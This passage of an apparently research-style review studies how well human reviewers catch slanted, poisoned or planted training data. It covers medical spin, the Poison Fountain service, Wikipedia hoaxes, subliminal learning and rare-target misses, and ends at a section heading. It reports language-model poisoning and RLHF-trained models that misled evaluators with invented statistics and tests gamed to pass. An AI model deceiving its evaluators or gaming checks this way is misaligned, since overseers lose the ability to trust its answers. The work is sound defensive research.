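Shinohara and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Japanese primary care doctors and got a different result (*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, 2017). They used five psychiatry abstracts and changed only the conclusions. If an abstract didn't state the trial's main result, they added it, so every reader could compare the conclusion with the data.

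Overstated conclusions had almost no effect on how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was (a difference of 0.07 points), but the doctors rated those conclusions 0.97 points lower for validity. This suggests that doctors can resist spin when they can see the main result. The finding doesn't clearly contradict the cancer experiment, because the doctors, the subject and the abstracts were all different. Some of the overstatement was also mild. One of the "overstated" conclusions made clear that exercise did not relieve hot flushes before it mentioned small improvements in sleep and mood.

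The validity question comes close to asking about slant, and a later analysis of the same experiment makes it possible to estimate how well the doctors did. In Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, a rating below 5 out of 10 counted as marking a conclusion down. Of 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 159 marked it down, a hit rate of 56 per cent. But many doctors also marked down sound conclusions. (The paper's counts and percentages for these disagree slightly, so some figures below are ranges.)

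| Doctors | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 41–43% | 0.3–0.4 |
| Had led clinical research | 67% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Had not led clinical research | 49% | 37–40% | 0.2–0.3 |

The doctors were correct about 57 per cent of the time, a d′ of 0.3 or 0.4. That is low for doctors reading about medicine with the relevant result on the page.

Doctors who had led research caught a larger share of the slanted conclusions than those who had not, but they also rejected half of the sound ones, so most of the difference is in how ready they were to criticise. Their d′ was slightly higher, but in samples of this size that could easily be chance. A developer who hired experienced researchers to catch more slanted text might find that they also rejected more good text.

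By contrast, doctors who had graduated longer ago were less likely to mark down overstated conclusions but equally likely to mark down sound ones, so they seem to have been worse at telling the two apart. Having attended a workshop on evaluating medical evidence made no clear difference.

These doctors typically spent less than three minutes on the task, and they weren't looking for anything in particular. The researchers chose the cut-off at 5, but using the whole rating scale gives a similar answer, since 0.97 points is about 0.4 standard deviations.

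Peer reviewers have more time and a duty to criticise, but they also miss a lot of spin. Reviewers of 128 papers about treatments, published in BioMed Central's medical journals between 2011 and 2013, found spin in 70 of them. Authors often removed what reviewers pointed out. But in 97 of the 128 papers, the abstract's conclusion contained spin that the reviewers had not identified. Reviewers therefore caught all the spin in that section in at most 24 per cent of the papers that had any there. In 19 cases, reviewers asked the authors to add spin.

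This is the closest medicine has to a test of unprompted detection, because the reviewers were doing their ordinary job on real papers. Their requests for more spin suggest that some of them regard it as normal scientific writing, and it is common. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 25 of 71 published trials on myeloma, a blood cancer, most often optimistic language about poor results, such as calling a non-significant finding "encouraging". A planted text that used such language would resemble much of the honest literature.

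### Researchers and machine-written abstracts

Soon after ChatGPT's release, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether researchers could recognise the chatbot's writing. The team gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals and asked it to write an abstract for each. Four team members, all used to reading abstracts, then sorted a mixture of real and generated ones. They flagged 68 per cent of the generated abstracts and 14 per cent of the real ones as generated, a d′ of about 1.5.

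That is far better than the crowdworkers did with GPT-3 in Clark and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't show that medical expertise made the difference. The researchers thought the generated abstracts were vague and formulaic, and some checked details such as trial registration numbers and spelling. Anyone who often reads abstracts could learn to use such clues. The experiment is also dated. It tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, using one simple prompt and the first answer it gave. Most of the frequent ChatGPT users that Russell and colleagues tested did much better on newer models, without being experts in the subject.

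Every generated abstract reported results from a study that had never taken place, so when the researchers missed one, they accepted a fictional study as real. This matters more to a curator than who wrote the abstracts. An expert's sense of what is plausible was of little use, because ChatGPT invented patient numbers that were about right for each subject, with large groups for hypertension and smaller ones for rarer diseases.

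### Time, sources and a specific question

Defenders of expert review can fairly object that many of these tests were unrealistic. A physician paid to spend an hour checking one answer, with a precise question and access to the literature, should do better than one who skims an abstract for three minutes.

The evidence that more time helps experts is weak. In the discrepancy experiment, people who took longer found somewhat more discrepancies, but they may have been more careful to begin with, and even they missed most of them.

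Asking reviewers a specific question seems more promising. The Japanese doctors showed signs of noticing overstatement when they rated validity, but not when they rated benefit. Yun and colleagues found an extreme version of this in language models. They gave 22 models, all now old, the 60 abstracts from the cancer experiment. When asked directly whether each abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 per cent of the time. Yet when rating the treatments, all the models, including those best at detecting spin, were swayed by it more than the clinicians had been. People may not work the same way, but experts who can recognise spin may not do so when asked only whether an answer is helpful and correct.

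The most useful questions name the fact to check. Suppose a supplier delivers this invented answer about the breast cancer trial:

> In a trial of 400 patients, treatment A was at least as effective as the alternative, and among patients who responded, the response lasted longer.

A physician who checked the answer against the published abstract would find support for both claims, because the abstract has the same slant. But a physician instructed to "Find the trial's main outcome, and check that the answer reports it" would immediately see that the answer doesn't mention that the difference was not significant. With that instruction, the physician only has to check whether a particular fact is present, rather than make a vague judgement about slant.

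The method depends on knowing in advance which fact a fair answer must include. Clinical trials suit it unusually well because researchers are supposed to name their main outcome before they start. Nobody registers in advance which considerations should decide whether a town builds a tram, so a transport expert would have to list them and might leave out any they thought unimportant.

### Errors that closer reading cannot reveal

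Some of the failures above happened although everything the reader needed was on the page. In other cases, even a perfect reader would have needed something else:

| What is wrong | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| A change in a table doesn't match the figures beside it | A calculator |
| "As effective as" describes a trial that found no significant difference | The main result and some statistics |
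| The abstract leaves out how many patients died | The full paper or the trial's data |
| The authors replaced the outcome they had planned to measure | The plan they registered before the trial |
| The patients never existed | Patient records or other evidence that the study took place |

Expertise helps in the lower rows mainly because the reviewer knows where to look. A cancer specialist knows that a trial should report deaths and might notice when an abstract omits them, but couldn't tell from the abstract whether the missing figures favoured the treatment. If the patients were invented, there may be no gap to notice, because averages and percentages give few clues about whether anyone collected the data.

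Access to the right document isn't always enough, as the replaced outcome shows. *COMPare*, a project that monitored 58 misreported trials, compared the outcomes reported in papers with those specified before the trials began. This check needs little judgement once someone has both documents. But when the project sent letters about the mismatches to the medical journal JAMA, the editors replied that they would not ordinarily consider letters that "simply note discrepancies with the trial registration". The check works only if the person who decides what to publish, or what to include in a training collection, accepts the outside document as the standard.

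Information about who paid for a text also comes from outside it, and bears more directly on whether there is an agenda. But experts don't necessarily give it much weight. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that stating a drug trial's funding or its authors' conflicts of interest had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in its conclusions. Doctors who read such a statement have a reason to look harder at the trial, but they still don't know what, if anything, is wrong with it.

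## Audits of real text collections and training data

Researchers prepared most of the texts in the experiments above as tests. Audits cover text already in circulation, sometimes put there to do harm, which is closer to what a curator of training data faces. However, the auditors mostly judged whether a text was true or who had written it, and slant came up only incidentally.

### Poison Fountain

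Around the start of 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a web service meant to spoil the data that AI companies collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the group as wanting "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Supporters who own websites forward visits from AI crawlers (programs that gather web pages for training) to the service, which answers each request with a newly generated document. About half of the documents are computer code, and most of the rest look like technical documentation.

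The errors are easy to miss. One news item describes a weather delay in a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. A piece of documentation gives advice for version 3.20 of the Python programming language, which doesn't exist. In one program, two branches are swapped, so it writes a blank whenever there is a value to save.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, of which 1,971 were usable. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 322 and decided by majority whether each document was defective, meaning that it contained a false factual claim, broken logic, a nonexistent software component or misuse of a real one. They found 219 documents (68.0 per cent) defective, with almost perfect agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.92).

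The trained students who labelled biased sentences for BABE reached an alpha of only 0.40. The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap between them and the researchers who reviewed Poison Fountain's documents. Reviewers can check whether Python 3.20 exists, but their judgments of bias can depend on their politics and on how much slant they tolerate. The Poison Fountain researchers had four criteria and knew that every document came from a service whose operators boast about its errors. They were looking for mistakes, not slant. Poison Fountain's makers want models to be worse at everything, so their documents contain no opinion for reviewers to detect.

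The researchers also couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate, because they didn't mix ordinary documents into the audit. Genuine code has faults too. Among Python files that use the standard library, an automatic check found references to nonexistent parts of it in 3.4 per cent of Poison Fountain's files and 3.8 per cent of files from a collection of real code. Rejecting files for that fault alone would therefore have removed a slightly larger share of the real ones.

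Even under these conditions, 103 of the 322 documents had no defect that a majority of the readers recognised. All 322 came from a supplier with a declared agenda, so if the task had been to catch planted examples, the readers would have caught 68 per cent. The other documents may be harmless in themselves, but a reviewer who read one of them and nothing else would have had no reason to distrust the supplier.

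Finding one defect doesn't help much with finding the next. Every defect the researchers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, because the service writes a new document each time. A reviewer who learned that the Fort Worth Astros were invented and searched the whole collection for them would find only the document they already had. A supplier who wants a model to favour buses over trams has to repeat that slant, which leaves a pattern across the batch, but a supplier who only wants to do damage can make a different mistake every time.

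Zhang and colleagues also gave six language models the same four criteria. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.57. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6 per cent of the documents, nearly the same share as the humans, but disagreed with them on almost a quarter of the documents. A developer who compared only the totals would have thought the model could adequately replace the human reviewers. The models had most trouble with broken logic and misused components, which a reader can notice only by following the whole document. None of the six was a leading model at the time, and the researchers used one prompt without adjusting it, so stronger models might do much better.

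### Text that nobody read

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages where developers look for data, stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address in the first half of 2026. That is a small number, but in earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden behaviour.

Pages that get into an archive may not get into a training collection. The one confirmed case where a page did involves a different tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public pretraining collection, and found one page from the maze. Part of the page is about "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and the population of Las Vegas.

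A person who read that nonsense page would have thrown it out immediately. FineWeb's builders rely on automatic filters, which accepted the page because it looked like ordinary English. A public filtering process for code likewise kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0 per cent of real ones. The nonsense page therefore shows what can get into a collection so large that people read almost none of it, but it is not evidence that reviewers are bad at noticing planted text.

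### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is much closer to a collection that people read item by item. Volunteers check new articles, anyone can challenge an old one, and the site keeps a public record of both. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) used these records to study 21,218 hoaxes on the English Wikipedia, mostly articles about invented people, places or events.

At the time, a trusted editor checked 80 per cent of new articles within an hour of their creation and 95 per cent within a day. Wikipedia calls this patrolling. The patroller could search the web, look up the references and see what else the article's creator had written. Editors flagged most of the hoaxes during this first check or very soon after it:

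| Time since the first check | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Kumar and colleagues find that patrollers flagged 83 per cent of hoaxes, catching 12,901 and letting 2,692 through. Editors wrongly flagged 960 genuine articles, which other editors later cleared. That number is small compared with the 21,218 hoaxes, so editors were not simply deleting anything odd. This is some of the best performance by human reviewers in the evidence, and it comes from people doing their normal work.

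All of these percentages leave out hoaxes that nobody had caught, and some certainly existed. Kumar and colleagues ran their detection software over Wikipedia's history and found an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, that had been on the site for nearly seven years. The missing hoaxes are likely to be the most convincing ones, so the true hit rate must be lower than 83 per cent, by an unknown amount. A developer who judged its reviewers by the planted examples they had found would have the same problem.

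Wikipedia hoaxes that survived their first day had a 50 per cent chance of surviving at least another month and an 18 per cent chance of surviving another year. This is partly because the clumsy ones had already gone, but scrutiny also drops after the first check. Having many readers didn't make up for that drop. Before anyone flagged them, 375 hoaxes received more than 1,000 page views and 24 received more than 10,000. One elaborate article, about an imaginary war called the Bicholim conflict, won "good article" status and kept it for about five years. Whoever gave it that status had graded it as a piece of work, much as a quality reviewer grades a training example.

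### Long articles look real

Kumar and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise a hoax from the text alone. They took 64 long-lived, frequently viewed hoaxes and 64 genuine articles with similar length, formatting and numbers of links. Crowdworkers saw a hoax and a genuine article side by side and had to say which was the hoax, without searching the web. Ten people judged each of 320 pairs, and they were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

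On the bell-curve model, a score of 66 per cent on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. The same people would be right about 61 per cent of the time if they saw articles one at a time and half were hoaxes. That is poor, but the researchers had chosen hoaxes that had already fooled many readers and had removed the most obvious differences in appearance.

The crowdworkers tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links to other Wikipedia pages. Length misled them, because the hoax was more often the longer of the two. The hardest hoaxes to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest ones. Content also mattered, and the hoax "Breast Touching Festival of China" fooled few people. But a dull, well-formatted biography of a nonexistent man could seem more credible than a clumsily written article about a real radio station in the Philippines, which most people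 took for a hoax.

Evidence from outside the article was more revealing. Software that considered the creator's past edits and whether other articles had mentioned the subject was right on 86 per cent of the same pairs. When it used only the article's appearance, it was right on 47 per cent, no better than chance. Reviewers of training data often see an answer with the supplier's name and history removed. This protects against favouritism, as the prestige experiment at the orthopaedic journal suggests, but it also withholds the sort of information that helped identify these hoaxes.

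A hoax about an invented person is easier to detect than a slanted article about a real one, because a single search may be enough to expose it. Kumar and colleagues left out false statements inside otherwise genuine articles because Wikipedia had no tag for finding them.

### Promotion and paid edits

Slant on Wikipedia often comes from people who want to promote something, and some of them pay for help. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that the public relations firm Portland Communications had used middlemen to alter clients' pages without disclosing it. Portland's clients included the state of Qatar. Unlike most of the examples so far, these edits were real text planted for paying clients.

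People who know the case draw different lessons from it. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says small edits make a claim seem credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism objected when an account on X used the investigation to call Wikipedia corrupt, and its *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* says the reporting had shown how difficult it was to get paid edits past the site's editors.

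Both could be right if editors remove the blatant changes and miss some of the mild ones. The case can't show how many they miss, because it includes only edits that were discovered.

### Machine-written articles and their sources

Wiki Education brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia. Some of them were pasting in text from chatbots, though they were not trying to mislead anyone. The organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running 3,078 articles from its programmes through an AI detector, which flagged 178. About half of the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

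They expected to find invented references but found them in only 7 per cent of the articles. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, which means that they contained a plausible sentence with a reference to a real, relevant source that didn't support it. This fault was harder to see than an invented reference. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a reference had it. Most of the edits that staff eventually removed had "seemed acceptable with a cursory review".

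A reviewer who checked only whether the references existed would have passed 93 per cent of these articles. Reading the references to find the claim caught far more problems, but it took the staff much longer than the writers had probably spent on the articles. The figures don't prove that machine-written articles are worse than others, because the organisation gives no comparable figure for the 2,900 articles that the detector passed, and newcomers writing by hand may also misuse sources.

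The organisation now removes flagged text from live articles and restores it only if the contributor can quote the source paragraph behind each claim. Developers could ask the same of their suppliers, which would move much of the work to the people who know where the text came from. This would be a good defence against invented claims but a weak one against slant, because the supplier of the slanted tram answer could produce an honest source for every sentence.

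Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a follow-up six months later, reports that the share of students' contributions flagged by the detector has fallen to just above 10 per cent since these interventions began. English Wikipedia also banned text from chatbots in March 2026. But Wiki Education cannot reliably measure how much machine-written text the detector misses, so some of the fall could be due to students learning to disguise it.

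Wikipedia editors mark suspected machine writing by hand. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 of these tags, placed between October 2024 and September 2026. Although 797 editors had placed at least one, three of them placed about 70 per cent of the tags that could be traced to an editor. An open collection with a huge number of potential reviewers can thus depend on a few people, and any blind spot they share will affect most of the result.

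The reasons editors gave mix up a text's source with its slant. Editors often treated an enthusiastic or promotional tone as a sign of AI, but high school and college students in Vermont, surveyed for comparison, associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that people often react to text that seems wrong for its setting, and praise is out of place in an encyclopedia. The researchers did not test whether the tags were correct.

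Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) found in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that new articles flagged by AI detectors were often self-promotional or took one side of a controversy. An editor looking for machine-written text may therefore remove slanted text by accident. This won't help catch a planted article written in the neutral tone that Wikipedia expects.

### What outsiders can learn about developers

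Researchers can study Wikipedia's failures because its records are public, but AI companies disclose much less. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies running commercial crawlers, including AI companies, publish neither what their crawlers fetch nor what they store. The researchers had to test filtering with four published processes, none of which was a company's own.

OpenAI and Anthropic mention their human trainers and crowdworkers, but outsiders can't tell from this how much of the data these people read or whether anyone has asked them to look for planted text. Research projects such as QUEST and PLLuM have been more specific about what people inspected, but the reviewers were checking quality.

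A company could publish what share of each collection its reviewers read and what instructions they get, without revealing the data. Outsiders could then at least tell whether a planted example is likely to be read by someone who has been told that such examples exist.

### When there is nothing to see

In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2024), You and Lowd had people judge planted training examples and concluded that such examples can look natural enough to get past human inspection. This is the closest direct test of whether annotators notice them.

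In some datasets, reading fails because the trait a model picks up has no visible connection with the text. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual demonstration. An experimenter instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats and then asks it to continue lists of numbers. The experimenter discards badly formatted answers and trains a second model, the student, on the rest. When later asked about its favourite animal, the student may also choose cats.

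A reviewer who opened this dataset would see 10,000 lists of numbers, with no mention of cats, no errors and no sign of a preference. Even with more time, the reviewer would find no reason to reject any of them.

The preference is in the data all the same, as a slight shift in which numbers the teacher tends to choose. Hu and colleagues show why with a short piece of mathematics. Suppose that someone wants to guess the instruction, s, that the teacher was given. They can score each guess by how badly the original model, when given that instruction, predicts the teacher's answers. On average over unlimited data, the score is

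loss(s) = H + D(s)

H is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's answers, which is the same for every guess. D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answers expected under instruction s differ from those expected under the true instruction. It is never negative and is zero for the true instruction. So no guess can do better than the true instruction, and under mild conditions every other guess does worse.

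Real datasets are finite and filtered, so the proof is only an approximate guide to them. Hu and colleagues still built a search method on this idea, and in 18 of 20 attempts the instruction it recovered named the right animal. The method requires the model's probabilities for every answer, which no human reader can estimate by looking at a list of numbers. In the batch of 200 tram answers, no single answer exposed the supplier either, but a person could count how many ended with the bus.

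The effect doesn't require machine-written numbers. Hu and colleagues also studied a method that keeps only the examples from real preference data that best agree with a hidden instruction. Each example is an ordinary pair of answers with the better one marked, and the person who marked it may have had no agenda. The agenda comes entirely from the choice of which pairs to keep. A reviewer could correctly approve every pair and still let through a dataset with an agenda. A hit rate for single examples would be meaningless, because none of them is planted in the usual sense.

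The risk to a developer depends on who supplies the data. Subliminal learning works most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model, and some models show none under the standard method. An outside supplier may not know which model the developer intends to train, or have access to it. But Hu and colleagues cite newer work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a wide enough range of subjects. In the same work, a model also passed on an attitude to political figures, which is more worrying than a preference for cats.

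## Experiments that change the conditions of review

An audit measures how reviewers performed under existing conditions, while experiments can change those conditions one at a time. A developer controls some of the conditions, such as reviewers' software, and a supplier with an agenda controls others, such as the wording of a planted example. Most of the experiments below had participants judge images or the truth of a text, and only one clearly had them judge slant.

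### When targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. When targets were rare, people missed a much larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their figures and lists replications with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

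Experts are susceptible too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known results into specialists' ordinary work, and also showed specialists the same cancers in a set where half the cases were positive. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets across millions of searches. Their data came from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

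| Study | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, baggage | 7% (1 image in 2) | 30% (1 image in 100) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% (1 case in 2) | 30% (ordinary clinical work) |
| Mitroff and Biggs, game | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing under 0.15% of the time) |

The mammogram study is more convincing than the game because the cancers were the same in both settings. The game compares different items, and the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise.

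Rarity seems to change how readily people report a target, but not how well they distinguish targets from everything else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their d′, which measures how well they distinguish targets, did not reliably change. Professionals' threshold for reporting shifted about as much as novices'. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

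To see what such a shift could do to a review of slanted text, take reviewer A from the opening example, who flagged 70 per cent of slanted answers and 10 per cent of balanced ones when there were equal numbers of each. If the change in the baggage experiment was entirely a change of threshold, the threshold moved by

z(93%) − z(70%) ≈ 0.95

standard deviations. With the same shift, reviewer A would flag only 33 per cent of slanted answers and about 1 per cent of balanced ones. That is a reasonable trade for someone who wants to avoid false alarms, but a bad one for a developer who is mainly worried about planted examples.

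Reviewers of training data may not shift this far. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right than in experiments without that feedback. When targets are rare, almost all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shift the other way and start counting milder cases as targets. Reviewers seldom learn whether an answer they accepted was planted, which might protect them from the larger shift.

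But people can also get their expectations from instructions. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students were told before each block what share of the pictures was cancerous, and they got no feedback after the practice rounds. When the share was 10 per cent, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells. Telling reviewers that planted examples are very rare could therefore be enough to make them miss more. Reviewers who have never heard of planted examples presumably don't expect any.

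More votes did not help with these cells. If each of three people has a probability p of being right about a cell, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is less than p whenever p is below one half. Epping and colleagues took majority votes of up to seven students, and at 10 per cent prevalence the miss rate rose as they added votes. When 25 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individuals were right more often than not, and voting reduced their errors.

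None of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected used running text. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is the nearest test with text. Its participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 per cent. According to the security company Kaspersky, there were only 33 participants, all students. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1 per cent group saw about 33 attacks in total.

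Tests with realistically low attack rates are scarce because they require so much reading. At a rate of 1 per cent, a participant has to read 5,000 emails to meet 50 attacks. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, which tested people on an equal mix of phishing and genuine emails, gives this as the reason realistic rates are hard to achieve. Content moderation is closer to a curator's work, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with moderators.

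Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the reason affects which remedy would work. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that they had answered too fast. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. An undo button would help a reviewer who clicked "accept" too quickly, and shorter sessions might help one whose mind had wandered, though the 2026 news experiments don't establish how fast reviewers tire. Neither would help a reviewer who read the slanted tram answer carefully and saw nothing wrong with it.

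### Confident wording

Chen and Shu's calm rewrites of false stories suggest that a supplier can make the reviewer's job harder through style alone. Two well-known experiments, both with long-outdated models, tested something similar by asking people who rate chatbot answers to judge whether the answers were true.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers, who did not see this instruction, marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers.

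The cautious answers give the clearest evidence that tone misled people. Crowdworkers thought these answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard, because the researchers designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find.

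Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these as irrelevant, but they also rated them less factual, although they had been told to judge facts independently of the question. Apparently, a bad impression on one criterion lowered the rating on another. If good impressions work the same way, reviewers may rate a planted example as more accurate because it is well organised and on topic.

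The second experiment was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce answers people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared answers from small models before and after such training. They paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers to questions about a long passage, and 10 students with programming experience to judge computer programs. The training barely made the models more accurate, but it made their mistakes harder to catch:

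| What people judged | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about a passage, trained on judgements of that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers about a passage, trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, people's overall error rate after training was 58.5 per cent, higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. They had three minutes per passage, but the passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read.

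The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and internally consistent arguments. Their programs got past evaluators by passing simple tests, which the researchers had rewarded the model for doing. Evaluators had ten minutes for each program and usually checked it by writing a few such tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. A supplier who knows a developer's checklist could similarly write examples to pass it.

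Later work has cast doubt on part of this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* who finds the setup unrealistic reports that Wen defends it as realistic.

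This dispute is about whether ordinary training makes models misleading. That matters less to a curator, because a supplier with an agenda can write misleading answers on purpose. The bugs were in how the researchers trained the model. The people who judged its answers still accepted many more of one set of wrong answers than of another, so the experiment is still useful evidence about reviewers who are short of time.

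Newer studies suggest that people still rely on superficial signs of quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged answers from several language models over three rounds and relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A supplier can easily provide all three, and Wiki Education's audit showed that a citation guarantees little.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels describing a text's source biased people's judgements of its reasoning more than language models' judgements. People gave relatively high marks for logic to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases. The remark about budgets in the slanted tram answer encourages readers to make one. People were also about as confident in their judgements when a text contained a fallacy as when it didn't, so a developer can't count on reviewers to feel unsure about the texts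 they misjudge.

### Reviewers who ask a language model

Some reviewers change the conditions of review themselves by asking a chatbot for help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists suspected AI use as one reason for removing annotators, but this doesn't show how common the practice is.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a milder, open version, in which the developer supplies the suggestions. In a pre-registered experiment, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with suggested labels from a language model and some without. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident and shifted their labels strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, the models' own scores rose sharply.

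A crowdworker who hands the whole task to a chatbot would probably follow it even more closely. If five reviewers consult the same chatbot, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single opinion would. The chatbot may also miss slant if the reviewer pastes in ordinary instructions about helpfulness and accuracy that don't mention it. Spin swayed the language models that Yun and colleagues tested when nobody asked them about it.

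### Highlights and critiques

Software can also point to suspicious passages and leave the decision to a person. *More Than Words* tested this on a judgement of slant by asking people whether Wikipedia text was promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text, another saw it with words highlighted, and a third saw it with sentences highlighted. The highlights marked what had most influenced a classifier's classification of the text, and covered up to about a tenth of it.

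| Display | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62% | 2,292 seconds |
| Highlighted words | 61% | 3,134 seconds |
| Highlighted sentences | 65% | 2,047 seconds |

The paper reports that highlighted sentences significantly improved accuracy, but in its own test the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The results, from 1,950 judgements in all, are compatible with anything from a slight loss of accuracy to a gain of about eight percentage points from highlighted sentences. Highlighted words made people take much longer, with no benefit. This may be because promotional tone comes from whole sentences, or because scattered highlights are distracting.

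Highlights can also reduce accuracy. When other participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, they were right 87 per cent of the time without highlights, 84 per cent with highlighted sentences and 80 per cent with highlighted words. The classifier was almost perfect on both tasks, but its highlights failed to convey the right answer. A highlight marks the text the classifier relied on without explaining what is wrong with it.

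A critique written by a language model could explain it. For the slanted tram answer, a useful critique might read:

> The answer describes costs in detail but does not mention capacity or running costs. It mentions projects that went over budget but none that succeeded.

This gives a reviewer two claims to check, much as telling a physician to find a trial's main outcome would help. But the same model could also generate a critique of the balanced answer for omitting noise or emissions, because every short answer omits something. A reviewer who follows critiques as readily as the crowdworkers followed suggested labels would then flag good answers. Developers should therefore test critiques on both slanted and balanced text, and count false alarms as well as hits.

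Wen and colleagues list critiques (Saunders and others, 2022; McAleese and others, 2024) among the ways to help human evaluators. They note that Saunders and others tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but most work on such assistance did not. Tests on obvious mistakes provide little evidence about whether assistance helps reviewers notice slant.

### Screening the data and auditing the model

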